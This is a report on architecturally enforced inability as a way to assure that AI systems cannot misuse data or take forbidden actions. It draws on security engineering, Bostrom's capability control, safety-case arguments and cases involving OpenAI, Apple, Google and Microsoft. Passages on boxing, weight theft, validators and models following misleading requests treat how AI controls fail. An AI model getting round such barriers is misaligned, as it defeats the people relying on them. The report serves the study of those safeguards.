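# Architecturally enforced inability as assurance about AI systems

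## Three reasons to believe an AI system will not do something

People who rely on an AI system often need to know that it will not do certain things, such as keep their data, send an email in their name or delete a file. Engineers can sometimes provide this assurance by building the system so that it cannot do them, rather than relying on anyone to refrain. This approach, called architecturally enforced inability, grew out of computer security and the safety engineering of chemical plants and medical machines, where people faced the same choice decades ago.

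A patient might photograph a hospital letter and ask a cloud assistant, an AI model that runs on a company's servers, to explain the diagnosis in plain words. The patient would like some reason to believe that nobody will use the letter again after the assistant has explained it.

The company may have promised, typically in its privacy policy, to delete conversations and not to train new models on them. Its staff can still break that promise, and the patient trusts them not to.

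A second reason is the model's disposition, its learned tendency to act or refrain when it could do either. Some assistants can save notes for later conversations or send messages, and training could make them decline to save or pass on medical details. This disposition affects only what the model itself does, not the logs and backups that ordinary software around it writes.

Or the company may have built the service so that the letter cannot be reused. The machine that handles the letter has no disk, no staff login and no route to the training data, and it clears its memory after sending the reply. The patient then has to judge the machine, but does not have to judge the company's honesty or the model's character directly.

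### The parts of an inability guarantee

An inability guarantee is a claim that a named event cannot happen, whatever the operator, the user or the model decides, as long as its stated assumptions hold. It has four parts, and nobody can properly check it if one is missing.

| Part | Meaning | In the case of the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden event | The particular use of data, or the particular action, that the guarantee rules out | Someone other than the patient reads the letter, or a copy of it outlasts the reply on the company's machines |
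| Threat model | Who might try to cause the forbidden event, with what access and resources | The company's administrators with full remote access, intruders on its network, other users, and the model; but not a person who takes the processor apart in a laboratory |
| Barrier | The component that makes the forbidden event impossible | An isolated processor with no disk, whose memory the administrators cannot read and whose only output is the encrypted reply |
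| Trusted base | All the hardware, software and people that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold | The processor and its maker, the software inside the isolated area, the people who reviewed that software, and the patient's own phone |

If the processor, the reviewed software and the phone work as they should, nobody with remote access to the company's machines can read the letter or keep a copy. A patient at home also needs a way to know which software the distant processor is running. The usual way is attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of what software it has loaded.

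The guarantee is deliberately narrow. It does not cover a wrong explanation of the diagnosis or hide the fact that the patient contacted the service.

### "Has not" and "cannot"

Suppose the company instead cites its record of a million letters with no known reuse. Even if no reuse went undetected, that record sets only a loose limit on the rate of reuse. If each request had the same independent chance *p* of reuse, the probability of no reuse in *n* requests would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which stays above 5 per cent for any *p* below roughly 3/*n*. A million requests without reuse are therefore compatible with a rate of about three per million, or about 300 reuses a day on a service that handles a hundred million requests a day.

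The independence assumption also fails in the most important cases, because an intruder does not choose letters at random and a company's policy change applies to every letter at once. The record also includes only the reuse that somebody noticed.

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) described this difficulty in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, where they called the prevention of all unauthorized use "a negative kind of requirement". To prove that a system meets it, one has to show that the designers anticipated every possible threat. Watching the system run reveals little about design errors that open unwanted paths, because normal use seldom includes attempts to take those paths. They concluded that someone has to inspect the protection mechanism line by line, and that it must therefore be small.

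This is why good evidence that a system cannot do something gives more assurance than evidence that it has not done it. A reviewer can examine the machine and find that it has no disk, and that finding still holds if an administrator later changes their mind.

The finding is still conditional. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that some mechanisms are logically impossible to defeat by systematic attack, so attackers instead wait for a hardware fault or search for a mistake in the implementation. Nobody can reliably estimate how long such a search will take. Saltzer and Schroeder also warned that focusing narrowly on unbeatable mechanisms can create false confidence in the system as a whole. Guarantees about actions are conditional in the same way. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) proves that a model's output cannot trigger a denied action, provided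 that the program checking each action is correct and no action bypasses it.

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine from the 1980s, is the best-known case in which a claim that a system cannot do something rested on the wrong trusted base. It treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed about a hundred times the beam current of electron treatment, and a rotating turntable had to place a filter in the beam to reduce the dose. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient could receive an enormous dose. According to *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had built its earlier Therac-20 with independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, which block the beam when a part is out of place. On the Therac-25, the company replaced many of the interlocks with software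 checks. In its 1983 safety analysis, it excluded software errors, yet put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, with no justification.

Six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. A hospital physicist estimated that the first, in Georgia, had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, where a normal single dose is around 200. In February 1986 the company wrote to a clinic in Washington State that an overdose was impossible. Over the next two months the machine overdosed two patients in Tyler, Texas, and the software problem came to light only after the second overdose.

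The Therac-20 contained the same software error that was behind the deaths in Tyler. Leveson and Turner report that its hardware interlocks had limited the consequences, and that nobody recognized the error until after the later accidents. The older machine's good record was therefore evidence about the interlocks and hardly any evidence about the software. Leveson and Turner caution against blaming the accidents on a single cause, and also describe cryptic error messages and a manufacturer slow to follow up complaints. But replacing the interlocks with software removed the one component that did not depend on the program being right. Thirty years later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain, which puts the program back into the trusted base.

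### Where the idea comes from

Saltzer and Schroeder thought no one knew how to build a flawless system, so they offered eight design principles to make flaws fewer and less serious. Three of these principles matter most for AI systems.

Under least privilege, every program and user has only the permissions the job requires. The program that explains the letter has to read it and write a reply. It does not need a password to the company's archive, so it should not have one.

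Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object, and Saltzer and Schroeder extended this to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. These are the hard cases for the hospital letter, because a crash report or a nightly backup can preserve text that the main program has discarded.

A system with fail-safe defaults refuses anything its rules don't explicitly allow. The argument for this is that mistakes are easier to notice. An error in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, and somebody soon complains, whereas an error in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

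Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that least privilege had become a staple of security practice but complete mediation had not become established. This is worrying for anyone who wants to guarantee that a system is unable to do something, because a check can't provide that guarantee if some requests can bypass it.

*Parallax* (2026) applies the same tradition to AI agents, models that act through software tools. It compares training or instructing a model to behave with asking computer users to follow a security policy that the operating system does not enforce. This approach works against accidental misuse but fails against a motivated attacker. The paper proposes making the component that reasons about actions unable to execute them, and placing an independent validator between reasoning and execution. It also argues that no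 mechanism at the level of language can make an agent safe. Its own remedy does not fully solve the problem, because any useful validator must permit some actions and a model can choose badly among those.

Chemical engineers have a related idea, which is to avoid hazards rather than control them. They began to study it systematically after a 1974 leak at a plant in Flixborough, England, caused one of the worst vapour-cloud explosions on record. In 1977 Trevor Kletz of the chemical company ICI gave a lecture titled "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". Engineers had usually identified a hazard and added protective equipment. In *Inherently Safer Plants*, Kletz instead recommends using less of the dangerous material, replacing it with a safer one, or dropping the operation. For example, a water spray is an active protection against fire, because someone or something has to turn it on, and the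 valves may not open. Fire insulation is passive, but a maintenance crew can take it off and forget to put it back. Using a non-flammable material removes the possibility of fire.

*Inherently Safer Design* (Hendershot, 2012) adds procedural measures, meaning rules and training, to inherent, passive and active ones. On this scale, a privacy policy is procedural, a program that strips names from stored conversations is active, and a service that never stores the letter comes close to inherent. Two of Hendershot's reservations also apply here. First, a process is inherently safer only with respect to a specific hazard, and a change that reduces one hazard may increase another. Second, the dangerous property is sometimes also the useful one, as with gasoline, which has to burn. Similarly, the assistant has to read the letter to explain it, but a designer can limit how much text the service holds,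 where, and for how long.

The best-known version of the distinction in writing about AI comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) deals with machines far more capable than people. Bostrom separates capability control, which limits what an AI can do, from motivation selection, which *Motivation selection method*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines as influencing what the AI wants to do. A reading guide to the book, *Superintelligence 13*, lists the main forms of capability control:

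- boxing, which minimizes contact between the AI and the outside world;
- incentives, which arrange matters so that cooperation is in the AI's interest;
- stunting, which limits the AI's abilities or its information;
- tripwires, which shut the system down if a test finds that it has crossed some boundary.

Only boxing and stunting are meant to make an AI unable to misbehave. An AI under incentives still can, and a tripwire works only if it catches the AI in time. Bostrom had doubts about boxing and stunting too. Boxing is difficult because a useful AI must interact with the world somehow and small interactions are hard to eliminate. Stunting may fail because a strong AI may infer a great deal from little information.

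### Inability of the surroundings and inability of the model

Boxing changes an AI's surroundings, while stunting changes the AI itself. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) made this difference part of a classification that people now use to argue about whether a system is safe to deploy. The paper defines a safety case as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It sorts the possible arguments into four kinds, which it illustrates with reasons one might believe that a robber will not steal a diamond.

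In an inability argument, the robber is an infant who cannot walk. In a control argument, the robber could steal the diamond if free, but is in jail. In a trustworthiness argument, the robber could steal it but will not, perhaps because of a strong commitment to the law. In a deference argument, the owner hires a security service and trusts its manager's assurance that the diamond is safe. The AI equivalent of the manager is an AI adviser that has been shown to be trustworthy and vouches for other systems.

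Clymer and colleagues use "inability" more narrowly than this report does. They reserve it for a model too weak to cause the harm in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. When the harm is impossible only because of restrictions, they call it control. An inability guarantee, as the term is used here, can rest on either. The isolated processor that handles the hospital letter is closer to control, but a control argument treats the model or its users as the threat and the developer as the one who builds the restrictions, whereas the patient's threat model includes the company that built them.

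Both kinds of inability can fail. A restriction in the model's surroundings stops working once the model runs somewhere else. Someone who stole the model's weights, the learned numbers that constitute it, could run it without restrictions, so Clymer and colleagues require the developer to have secured the weights before making any control argument. Inability of the model itself remains wherever the weights are run, but the evidence for it is that the model failed test tasks even after extra training, and further training may supply what was missing. This kind of inability is also likely to disappear as models improve. Clymer and colleagues rated arguments from missing capabilities as potentially strong but weak in scalability, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. They rated control arguments moderate to strong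 in scalability. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how the United States could credibly reassure other countries about its future AI, likewise predicts that dangerous capabilities will emerge as a by-product of general progress, so guaranteeing their absence would require removing or suppressing them.

A model that refuses a request has neither kind of inability, although the literature does not always distinguish refusal from inability. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define a class of "capability-based" claims, with examples that include both limits on a model's access to tools and refusal policies. These need different evidence. A model without access to email cannot send the patient's letter to anyone, however a user or an attacker words the request. A model trained to refuse still has the means to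 send it, and *Demonstrating Restraint* describes reliable refusal as an unsolved technical problem.

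## When removing an ability is worth more than a promise

A company that promises not to reuse its customers' data, or not to sell its models for some purpose, may well mean it. The promise can still fail years later because the company's interests shift, a new owner takes over, a court orders otherwise, an employee defects or an intruder gets in. Removing the ability protects against all of these to some degree, but it costs money and makes the system less useful, and somebody may be able to restore the ability.

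### How sincere promises fail

Google's reversal on weapons is a well-documented case of changed interests. In 2018 the company published AI principles that included promises not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. Nusca (2025), in *Google's AI views evolve in an 'increasingly complex geopolitical landscape'*, traces these promises to employees' protests against a Pentagon project that used AI to improve weapons targeting. Google removed the promises in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, pointed to a global competition for leadership in AI. They wrote that democracies should lead in AI development, and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that, among other things, supports national security.

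The pledge stood for almost seven years, and nothing in this history suggests that Google made it in bad faith. But the pressure that produced it had weakened. Nusca recounts that when dozens of employees protested against an Israeli military contract in early 2024, the company fired them. Google had never given up the technical means to do the work, so it only had to edit a published document to drop the pledge.

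A change of owner can have the same effect more suddenly. Whoever buys a company usually gets its servers, its stored data and the power to rewrite its policies. Customers who trusted the founders had no chance to judge the buyer. But the buyer cannot acquire data that the old owner never stored.

Insiders and intruders can break a company's promise even while its management is trying to keep it. The risk grows with the number of people who have access. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 200 administrators has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing that access in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 2 per cent. Even if every administrator is honest, an intruder can get in by stealing one administrator's password.

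### A court order to keep deleted chats

A court can force a company to break a promise it still wants to keep. OpenAI promised to erase deleted ChatGPT chats from its systems within 30 days, unless it had to keep them for legal or security reasons. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles, and other publishers joined it. They wanted the chat logs as evidence.

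Magistrate Judge Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, recounts a January 2025 hearing at which Wang refused a blanket order to preserve the logs. Wang asked OpenAI whether it could set apart or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted, and what legal issue explained "why you can't, as opposed to why you would not". OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world, neither of which was a technical obstacle. On 13 May Wang ordered the company to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, including those that a user or a privacy law required it to delete.

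In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), OpenAI called the demand an overreach that conflicted with its privacy commitments. The company complied with the order while it appealed. The order covered users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as most businesses using OpenAI's API.

The order did not affect two groups of customers, for different reasons. The court clarified on 27 May that it did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise customers, but OpenAI did store their conversations, so a differently worded order could have included them. For businesses with a "zero data retention" agreement, OpenAI had nothing to preserve because, according to the company, it never stored their prompts or the answers.

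This is the clearest comparison available between promising to delete data and being unable to produce it, because OpenAI faced the same order in both situations. However, customers had only OpenAI's word that it stored nothing. The order also concerned logs that OpenAI would otherwise have deleted, so it did not test what would happen if a court told a company to start recording.

OpenAI's duty to keep new chats lasted until 26 September 2025. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to web domains the publishers had named. A person in the United States who deleted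 a chat that summer therefore could not count on OpenAI to erase it even after the order ended. OpenAI also promised that only a small, audited legal and security team could open the stored data.

The dispute then moved to chats that users had not deleted. In January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders that OpenAI hand over 20 million logs, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. The logs dated from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded deleted, temporary and Enterprise chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. Wang had weighed users' privacy and relied on three safeguards, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026): the sample was far smaller than the tens of billions of logs in existence, identifying details were removed, and a protective order limited use of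 the evidence.

In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). The publishers wanted still more, and in July they asked the court to punish OpenAI for what one of their lawyers called hiding and destroying evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). At the start of November the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the court could decide the case without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026). Once a company holds a large store of conversations, it no longer decides alone who reads them, though none of this shows that the judges were wrong to want the evidence.

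### An inability withdrawn under pressure

Apple had gone further than promising to delete data. Its iCloud storage service has an optional setting, Advanced Data Protection, that keeps the encryption keys for backups, photos, notes and other files on the user's own devices, so Apple cannot decrypt them. Under the standard setting, Apple holds the keys in its data centres and can decrypt the files if it receives a lawful demand.

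In early 2025 The Washington Post reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to make that data accessible. The reported demand covered users worldwide. The order was a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Keenan and Basri (2026), in *The Ticker Tape*, explain that such a notice obliges a company to develop and maintain the ability to help when a warrant arrives, but does not itself authorize surveillance. The obligation can include removing encryption that the company has applied. The government was demanding that Apple restore an ability it had removed by design.

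Apple responded in February 2025 by withdrawing the setting from British users who had not yet turned it on. Ten categories of their data, including backups, photos and notes, now have only standard protection. Another 15 categories, such as health data and stored passwords, remain end-to-end encrypted, so only the user's devices can decrypt them. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, says that Apple appears to have complied in effect by withdrawing the setting, although the text of the notice is still secret.

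The protection was harder to remove for people who already used it. Apple says it cannot turn the setting off for them automatically, so it will give them a period to turn it off themselves if they want to keep their iCloud accounts. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) notes that the news site MacRumors reported on 19 November 2026 that there was still no deadline. Almost two years after the demand, Apple still could not read these users' older files, while new British customers could not get the same protection.

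The demand has changed over time. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. In October the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a new order in September, which observers believed applied only to British users. Apple's first legal challenge ended because of what the Investigatory Powers Tribunal called a change of circumstances, and the company brought a second in July 2026. On 19 November the tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), confirmed over the government's objection that the government had given Apple a notice. They have yet to decide whether the notice is lawful, and the parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

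The law forbids a company that receives such a notice from revealing it without permission. The public found out about the notice through press leaks, and British users could see that Apple had removed a setting. If Apple had held the keys from the start, it could have complied without changing anything that a user would notice.

### Giving up an option

The economist Thomas Schelling explained why it can be useful to lose an ability. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house that is worth only $16,000 to anyone else. If the buyer announces that $16,000 is his limit, the seller has little reason to believe him. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and must forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 for the house would now cost him $22,000, more than it is worth to him. A seller who knows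 about the bet has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

The buyer gains by making his own options worse, but only if the seller knows about the bet and the buyer can't quietly cancel it. Schelling also observed that being open to lawsuits is valuable to a company, since nobody would lend to a borrower that no one could sue. A contract with a penalty is a commitment of this kind, in which the company can still break its word but doing so is expensive. An inability guarantee removes the option of breaking it, within the guarantee's stated assumptions.

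Giving up an ability can also make pressure pointless. A shop with a time-locked safe posts a notice that the staff cannot open it, so a robber gains nothing by threatening them. A company without the encryption keys to its customers' files is in a similar position when someone demands the files. The British case shows how a government can get around this by demanding that the company redesign its system so that it can decrypt them.

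It therefore matters who could restore the ability, what it would cost them, and whether the people relying on its absence would notice.

| Assurance | Who could undo it | What it would take | Would users notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's 2018 pledge | Google's management | Editing its published principles | Yes, afterwards |
| OpenAI's deletion of chats within 30 days | OpenAI, or a court with authority over it | Keeping files that already exist | Only because the court order was public |
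| OpenAI's zero data retention | OpenAI, perhaps under a court order | Changing the service so that it records requests | Probably not from the outside |
| Apple's optional encryption, for existing users | The user, or Apple through a change to its software | The user's cooperation, or altered software on the user's device | Yes in the first case, perhaps not in the second |

Even though Apple has no keys to its customers' data, they still have to trust the company not to restore its access through a software update. A better design makes it harder to restore access secretly. For example, Apple's private cloud for AI requests is meant to let outsiders check which software it runs.

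### A rule for choosing

Let P_promise be the probability that a promise fails over the period that matters, and P_barrier the probability that a barrier fails. L is the loss if the forbidden event happens. C is the cost of the barrier, in money and in lost usefulness. The expected cost of relying on the promise is P_promise × L, and the expected cost of relying on the barrier is P_barrier × L + C. The barrier is therefore the better choice when

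**(P_promise − P_barrier) × L > C**

Suppose that a promise has a 3 per cent chance of failing each year and a barrier has a 0.5 per cent chance. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured such rates for AI companies. Over ten years, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26.3 per cent, for the promise and 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or 4.9 per cent, for the barrier. The barrier is therefore worth up to 21.4 per cent of the loss that a failure would cause. If a leak would cost $10 million, that is up to $2.14 million, so the barrier is worth buying if it costs $1 million over the decade but not if it costs $3 million.

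The calculation counts only the first breach and assumes that the yearly chance of one stays the same whatever happened in earlier years. That assumption often fails, and the true risk can be lower or higher as a result. Suppose half of all companies would never break the promise and the other half have a 6 per cent chance of breaking it each year. The average in the first year is still 3 per cent, but a customer who cannot tell the two kinds apart faces a ten-year risk of 23.1 per cent instead of 26.3, because the failures are concentrated among the unreliable companies. If instead the yearly chance is 3 per cent for five years and a new owner then raises it to 10 per cent for the next five, the ten-year risk is 49.3 per cent.

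Barriers have a similar problem. A design flaw is there from the first day, and the yearly figure is only the chance that somebody finds it. Once an attacker publishes the flaw, the risk can jump from half a per cent to near certainty until the operator installs a fix. P_barrier must also include the chance that someone withdraws the barrier, as Apple did.

Breaches are also correlated across customers. A court order or a faulty processor can affect millions of people at once, so an operator deciding for all of them should take L to be their combined loss. Some of that loss may be impossible to repair, such as when a stranger learns someone's diagnosis. A contract with a penalty may be enough for losses that a company can refund, such as a wrongly charged fee.

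The three cases above are well known because they went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate the probabilities. But the rule can be useful without exact figures. A barrier that costs 1 per cent of the possible loss is worth buying if it lowers the probability of a breach by more than one percentage point. A buyer can often judge whether that is plausible.

### Cloud-only deployment as a safeguard against autonomous weapons

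Real agreements often mix barriers with promises. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply models to the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, for use on classified networks. Anthropic had failed to reach a deal, and said it did not believe the contracts it had seen would uphold its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out the same two limits and adds a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. The company also addressed the use of its models to power autonomous weapons, writing that it was "confident that this cannot happen".

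The company gave several reasons for that confidence, and they are of different kinds.

| Part of the agreement | Kind of assurance | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The models run in the cloud and not on "edge" devices, such as a computer on board a drone | Inability, as far as the Department is concerned | OpenAI agrees to supply such devices, or someone obtains a copy of the model |
| OpenAI supplies only models with safety training | Disposition | The model misjudges a request or follows a misleading one |
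| OpenAI runs filters and classifiers, programs that try to recognize forbidden uses, and can update them | Continuing control by the operator | The classifiers miss a use, or OpenAI relaxes them |
| OpenAI engineers and researchers with security clearance work alongside the Department | Continuing control by the operator | They see too little, or OpenAI withdraws them |
| Contract terms limit use for weapons and surveillance | Promise | The parties disagree about the terms, breach them or replace them |

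Only the first row removes an ability. A weapon that carries no copy of the model cannot run it after losing its connection. This is a real restriction because an enemy can jam radio links, which makes a weapon that depends on a distant data centre unreliable in war. Cloud deployment also lets OpenAI cut off the service, which it couldn't do with copies installed in thousands of drones.

OpenAI went further and argued that a cloud service could not power fully autonomous weapons, because they would require edge deployment. That is true of a weapon that must work without a connection. But a connected drone could send pictures to the cloud and receive instructions back, with no person involved. A model in the cloud could also choose targets in advance and leave simpler software on the weapon to find them. Keeping the model in the cloud prevents neither arrangement, so preventing them depends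 on OpenAI's classifiers, its staff and the contract.

Critics found wide loopholes in the contract language and complained that it mostly refers back to existing law. The published terms allow "all lawful purposes" and bar the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. They also cite the Department's directive on autonomous weapons, which calls for appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force but does not ban such weapons.

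OpenAI said the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes to policy would not loosen the agreement. In the published passages, the directive is cited with a version date, but the more general phrase about Department policy has no date. If the government broke the terms, OpenAI could end the contract, which would stop further use but not undo what had already happened.

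OpenAI also argues more broadly that several imperfect layers are better than one. It wrote that other laboratories had reduced their technical safeguards in national security work and relied mainly on usage policies, and that its own arrangement let it check independently that nobody crossed its limits. The layers help if they fail for different reasons. But OpenAI is responsible for most of them, and one decision by its management could weaken the cloud restriction, the classifiers and the staffing together. Outsiders might not learn of it because the work is classified.

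Surveillance is a harder case for the agreement. OpenAI again wrote that it was confident misuse "cannot happen", but this time its reasons were the safety software, the contract, existing law and its own staff. It did not cite cloud-only deployment, which would do little to prevent surveillance because cloud services are well suited to searching large collections of personal data. On 2 March the company announced stronger terms, which bar intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial suppliers. The Department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the service. These changes further restrict what the Department is allowed to do, but they don't remove its technical ability to do it.

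### When a promise is the better choice

The cost C includes needs that nobody foresaw when the barrier was built. If someone turns on Apple's optional encryption and then loses access to the account, Apple cannot recover the files. It therefore has users set up a recovery key or a trusted contact first, and recovering the files depends on one of these or on a device passcode. The patient who asked a cloud assistant to explain a hospital letter may later want to show the explanation to another doctor, or to complain that it was wrong, but a service that kept nothing cannot provide a copy. Patients can avoid most of this loss by saving the explanation themselves, if they think of it in time.

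Emergencies provide a stronger argument. The British government defends its demand to Apple by arguing that terrorists and child abusers should not be beyond the reach of the law. A spokesperson quoted by Martin compared encrypted storage with a home or a parcel, which a judge can authorize the police to search. On this view, a company that makes access impossible has already settled a question that a court should decide case by case. The publishers suing OpenAI could make a similar argument about evidence. A promise with a legal exception lets a judge weigh the interests, as Wang did in limiting the sample and protecting users' identities.

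An ability kept for emergencies is available all the time, so whoever holds it could use it to carry out a bad warrant or lose it to an intruder. Designers can reduce this risk by dividing an emergency key among several people and publishing each use. This makes restoring the ability slower and more visible, but it also requires trusting those people. Whether the arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often real emergencies occur and how much harm the delay would do.

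Some aims are too vague to build into a machine. An engineer can prevent a program from opening a network connection because the computer can detect each attempt. But the computer has no comparable test for whether surveillance is "mass" or whether an official is conducting it "intentionally". The same database search may serve a lawful investigation or a campaign against political opponents, and the difference lies in facts outside the computer. An engineer can build a cruder barrier, such as one that denies access to the whole database, but this also blocks the lawful search. Where that loss is too great, people have to rely on a rule that someone interprets and that a court or an auditor can enforce.

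## Processing on the user's own device

The most direct way to stop a company from keeping the hospital letter is to avoid sending it there. A phone or laptop can run a small model by itself, once it has downloaded and stored the model's weights. When the patient photographs the letter, the phone loads the weights into memory, runs the model on the photo and shows the explanation on the screen. The model, the letter and the answer are all on a machine the patient owns.

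Processing the letter on the user's phone rules out several forbidden events. The company has no copy of the letter, so it can't add it to the training data for its next model, and no court can order the company to preserve it, as one did with deleted ChatGPT conversations. Nobody can search millions of letters in one place, because they are stored on millions of separate phones.

An app can run its model on the phone and still upload the user's text afterwards, in a backup, a crash report or usage statistics. Chung and Badhe (2026), in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, point out that local processing determines only where the computing happens, not which data an assistant collects, what it stores or where it sends the results. Guaranteeing that the text stays on the device therefore also requires a barrier that blocks outgoing data.

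### A component without network access

Google built such a barrier into Android 12, in a part of the system called the Private Compute Core. It contains features that handle unusually sensitive material, such as Smart Reply, which reads the messages on the screen to suggest answers, and Live Caption, which transcribes whatever audio the phone is playing. *Private Compute Core Architecture* (Marchiori, de Haas and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google confined these features. An Android program needs a permission called INTERNET to open a network connection, and the package that contains these features does not have it. Google has not published the package's code, but anyone can inspect its permissions on their own phone. Google says that most sensitive permissions can change only with an operating system update.

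A program without network access could still pass data to a program that has it. Android therefore keeps a list of the programs the package may communicate with directly. The list includes the contacts store, the telephone software and Private Compute Services, a separate program whose code is published and which handles all of the package's network traffic. Private Compute Services can download models that are the same for every user, look up entries in an online database without revealing which ones, and contribute to statistics that reach Google only as totals over many phones.

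Even a restricted interface can leak information. Smart Reply's suggestions appear above the keyboard, which may come from another company. Android hides the text of the suggestions from the keyboard app, but the app can detect how many there are. If the list kept shrinking to match what the user typed, the app could infer the hidden text from the changing count. Google's engineers therefore made the list stop responding to typing after a few keystrokes.

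Outsiders can check more here than with an ordinary privacy policy. Google publishes the rules on which data may enter the statistics, but the code that enforces them is in the unpublished package. Outsiders can therefore examine how data leaves the device, but they have to trust Google about part of what is sent.

The barrier also covers only the features inside it. A medical app that the patient installs runs outside the Private Compute Core and usually has its own network access. Such an app can use Gemini Nano, Google's on-device model, through an Android service that, according to its documentation, keeps no requests. Chung and Badhe, who both work for Google, note that this does not restrict what the app itself stores or sends. They also want the service tested to check whether it keeps requests, because a published design does not show how the running software behaves.

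### Records that stay on the device

Data that never leaves a computer can still reach the wrong person. Microsoft's Recall feature for Windows takes frequent screenshots so that users can search for anything they have seen. If the patient opens the hospital letter on a laptop running Recall, the feature may keep a picture of it. When the first compatible computers went on sale in June 2024, security researchers found that Recall did not encrypt its local databases, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Details How it Made Windows 11's Recall Feature More Secure*. Microsoft apologized and withdrew the feature to rework it.

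Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) describes the new design. Recall is off unless the user turns it on. It encrypts every picture, and a security chip protects the keys. The keys work only inside an enclave, an area of memory that even the computer's administrators cannot read. To search the pictures, the user must sign in with a face or fingerprint, or sometimes a PIN.

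The enclave must release a picture when its owner asks for it, and the program that displays the picture runs outside the enclave. Microsoft limited how long each sign-in lasts to restrict malware that tries to "ride along" with the user. In April 2026 the researcher Alexander Hagenah showed that a tool called TotalRecall Reloaded could still extract the data, according to the OECD's *Microsoft's AI-Powered Recall Feature Still Exposes Sensitive User Data Despite Security Overhaul* (2026). TechSpot reports that the tool needs the user to sign in and then collects the data through a Windows process that receives it, without breaking the encryption. Microsoft replied that this was not a vulnerability.

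Microsoft had promised only to restrict such malware, and the tool does not contradict that. But a user who reads that Recall "always" encrypts its pictures may well expect more protection. A program running with the user's permissions may be able to copy anything the user can see on the screen, so the surest protection is to record less, an application of Kletz's advice for chemical plants. *Microsoft's Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* (Huculak, 2026) describes an app Microsoft is testing that saves only what the user selects.

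Recall also extracts the text from each picture and builds a search index from it, which makes a record harder to delete later. Chung and Badhe treat the text and the index as separate records that a deletion must also remove. They add that local storage does little to keep out some people, such as an abusive partner who shares the computer or an employer who manages it.

### Updates and scanning for someone else

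The operating system's supplier can change any of these arrangements. Chung and Badhe include the supplier in the trusted base because a malicious one could read local files, install a hostile update and forge what the user sees. A less dramatic change is more likely. The 2025 version of an Apple toolkit for app developers ran a text model only on the device, but in 2026 Apple let developers choose cloud models too. After an update, an app that explained letters on the phone could start sending them to a server, although the phone would not switch to a cloud model by itself.

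An update can also make the device work for someone other than its owner. In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to find images of child sexual abuse among photos about to be uploaded to its iCloud storage. The phone would compute a fingerprint of each photo, designed to stay the same after resizing and similar small changes, and compare it with a list of fingerprints of known abuse images. Users could avoid the scan by not backing up their photos to iCloud.

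*Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a report by 14 security researchers, called scanning of this kind bulk interception spread over many devices. Antivirus programs also scan a user's files, but to protect the user. The researchers warned that only policy would stop the list of targeted material from growing to include lawful material that a government dislikes, and that only "the lack of a software update" would stop the scan from extending to text and voice. Users could not inspect the list to see whether it had grown. The method can also flag innocent pictures, and a knowledgeable offender can evade it.

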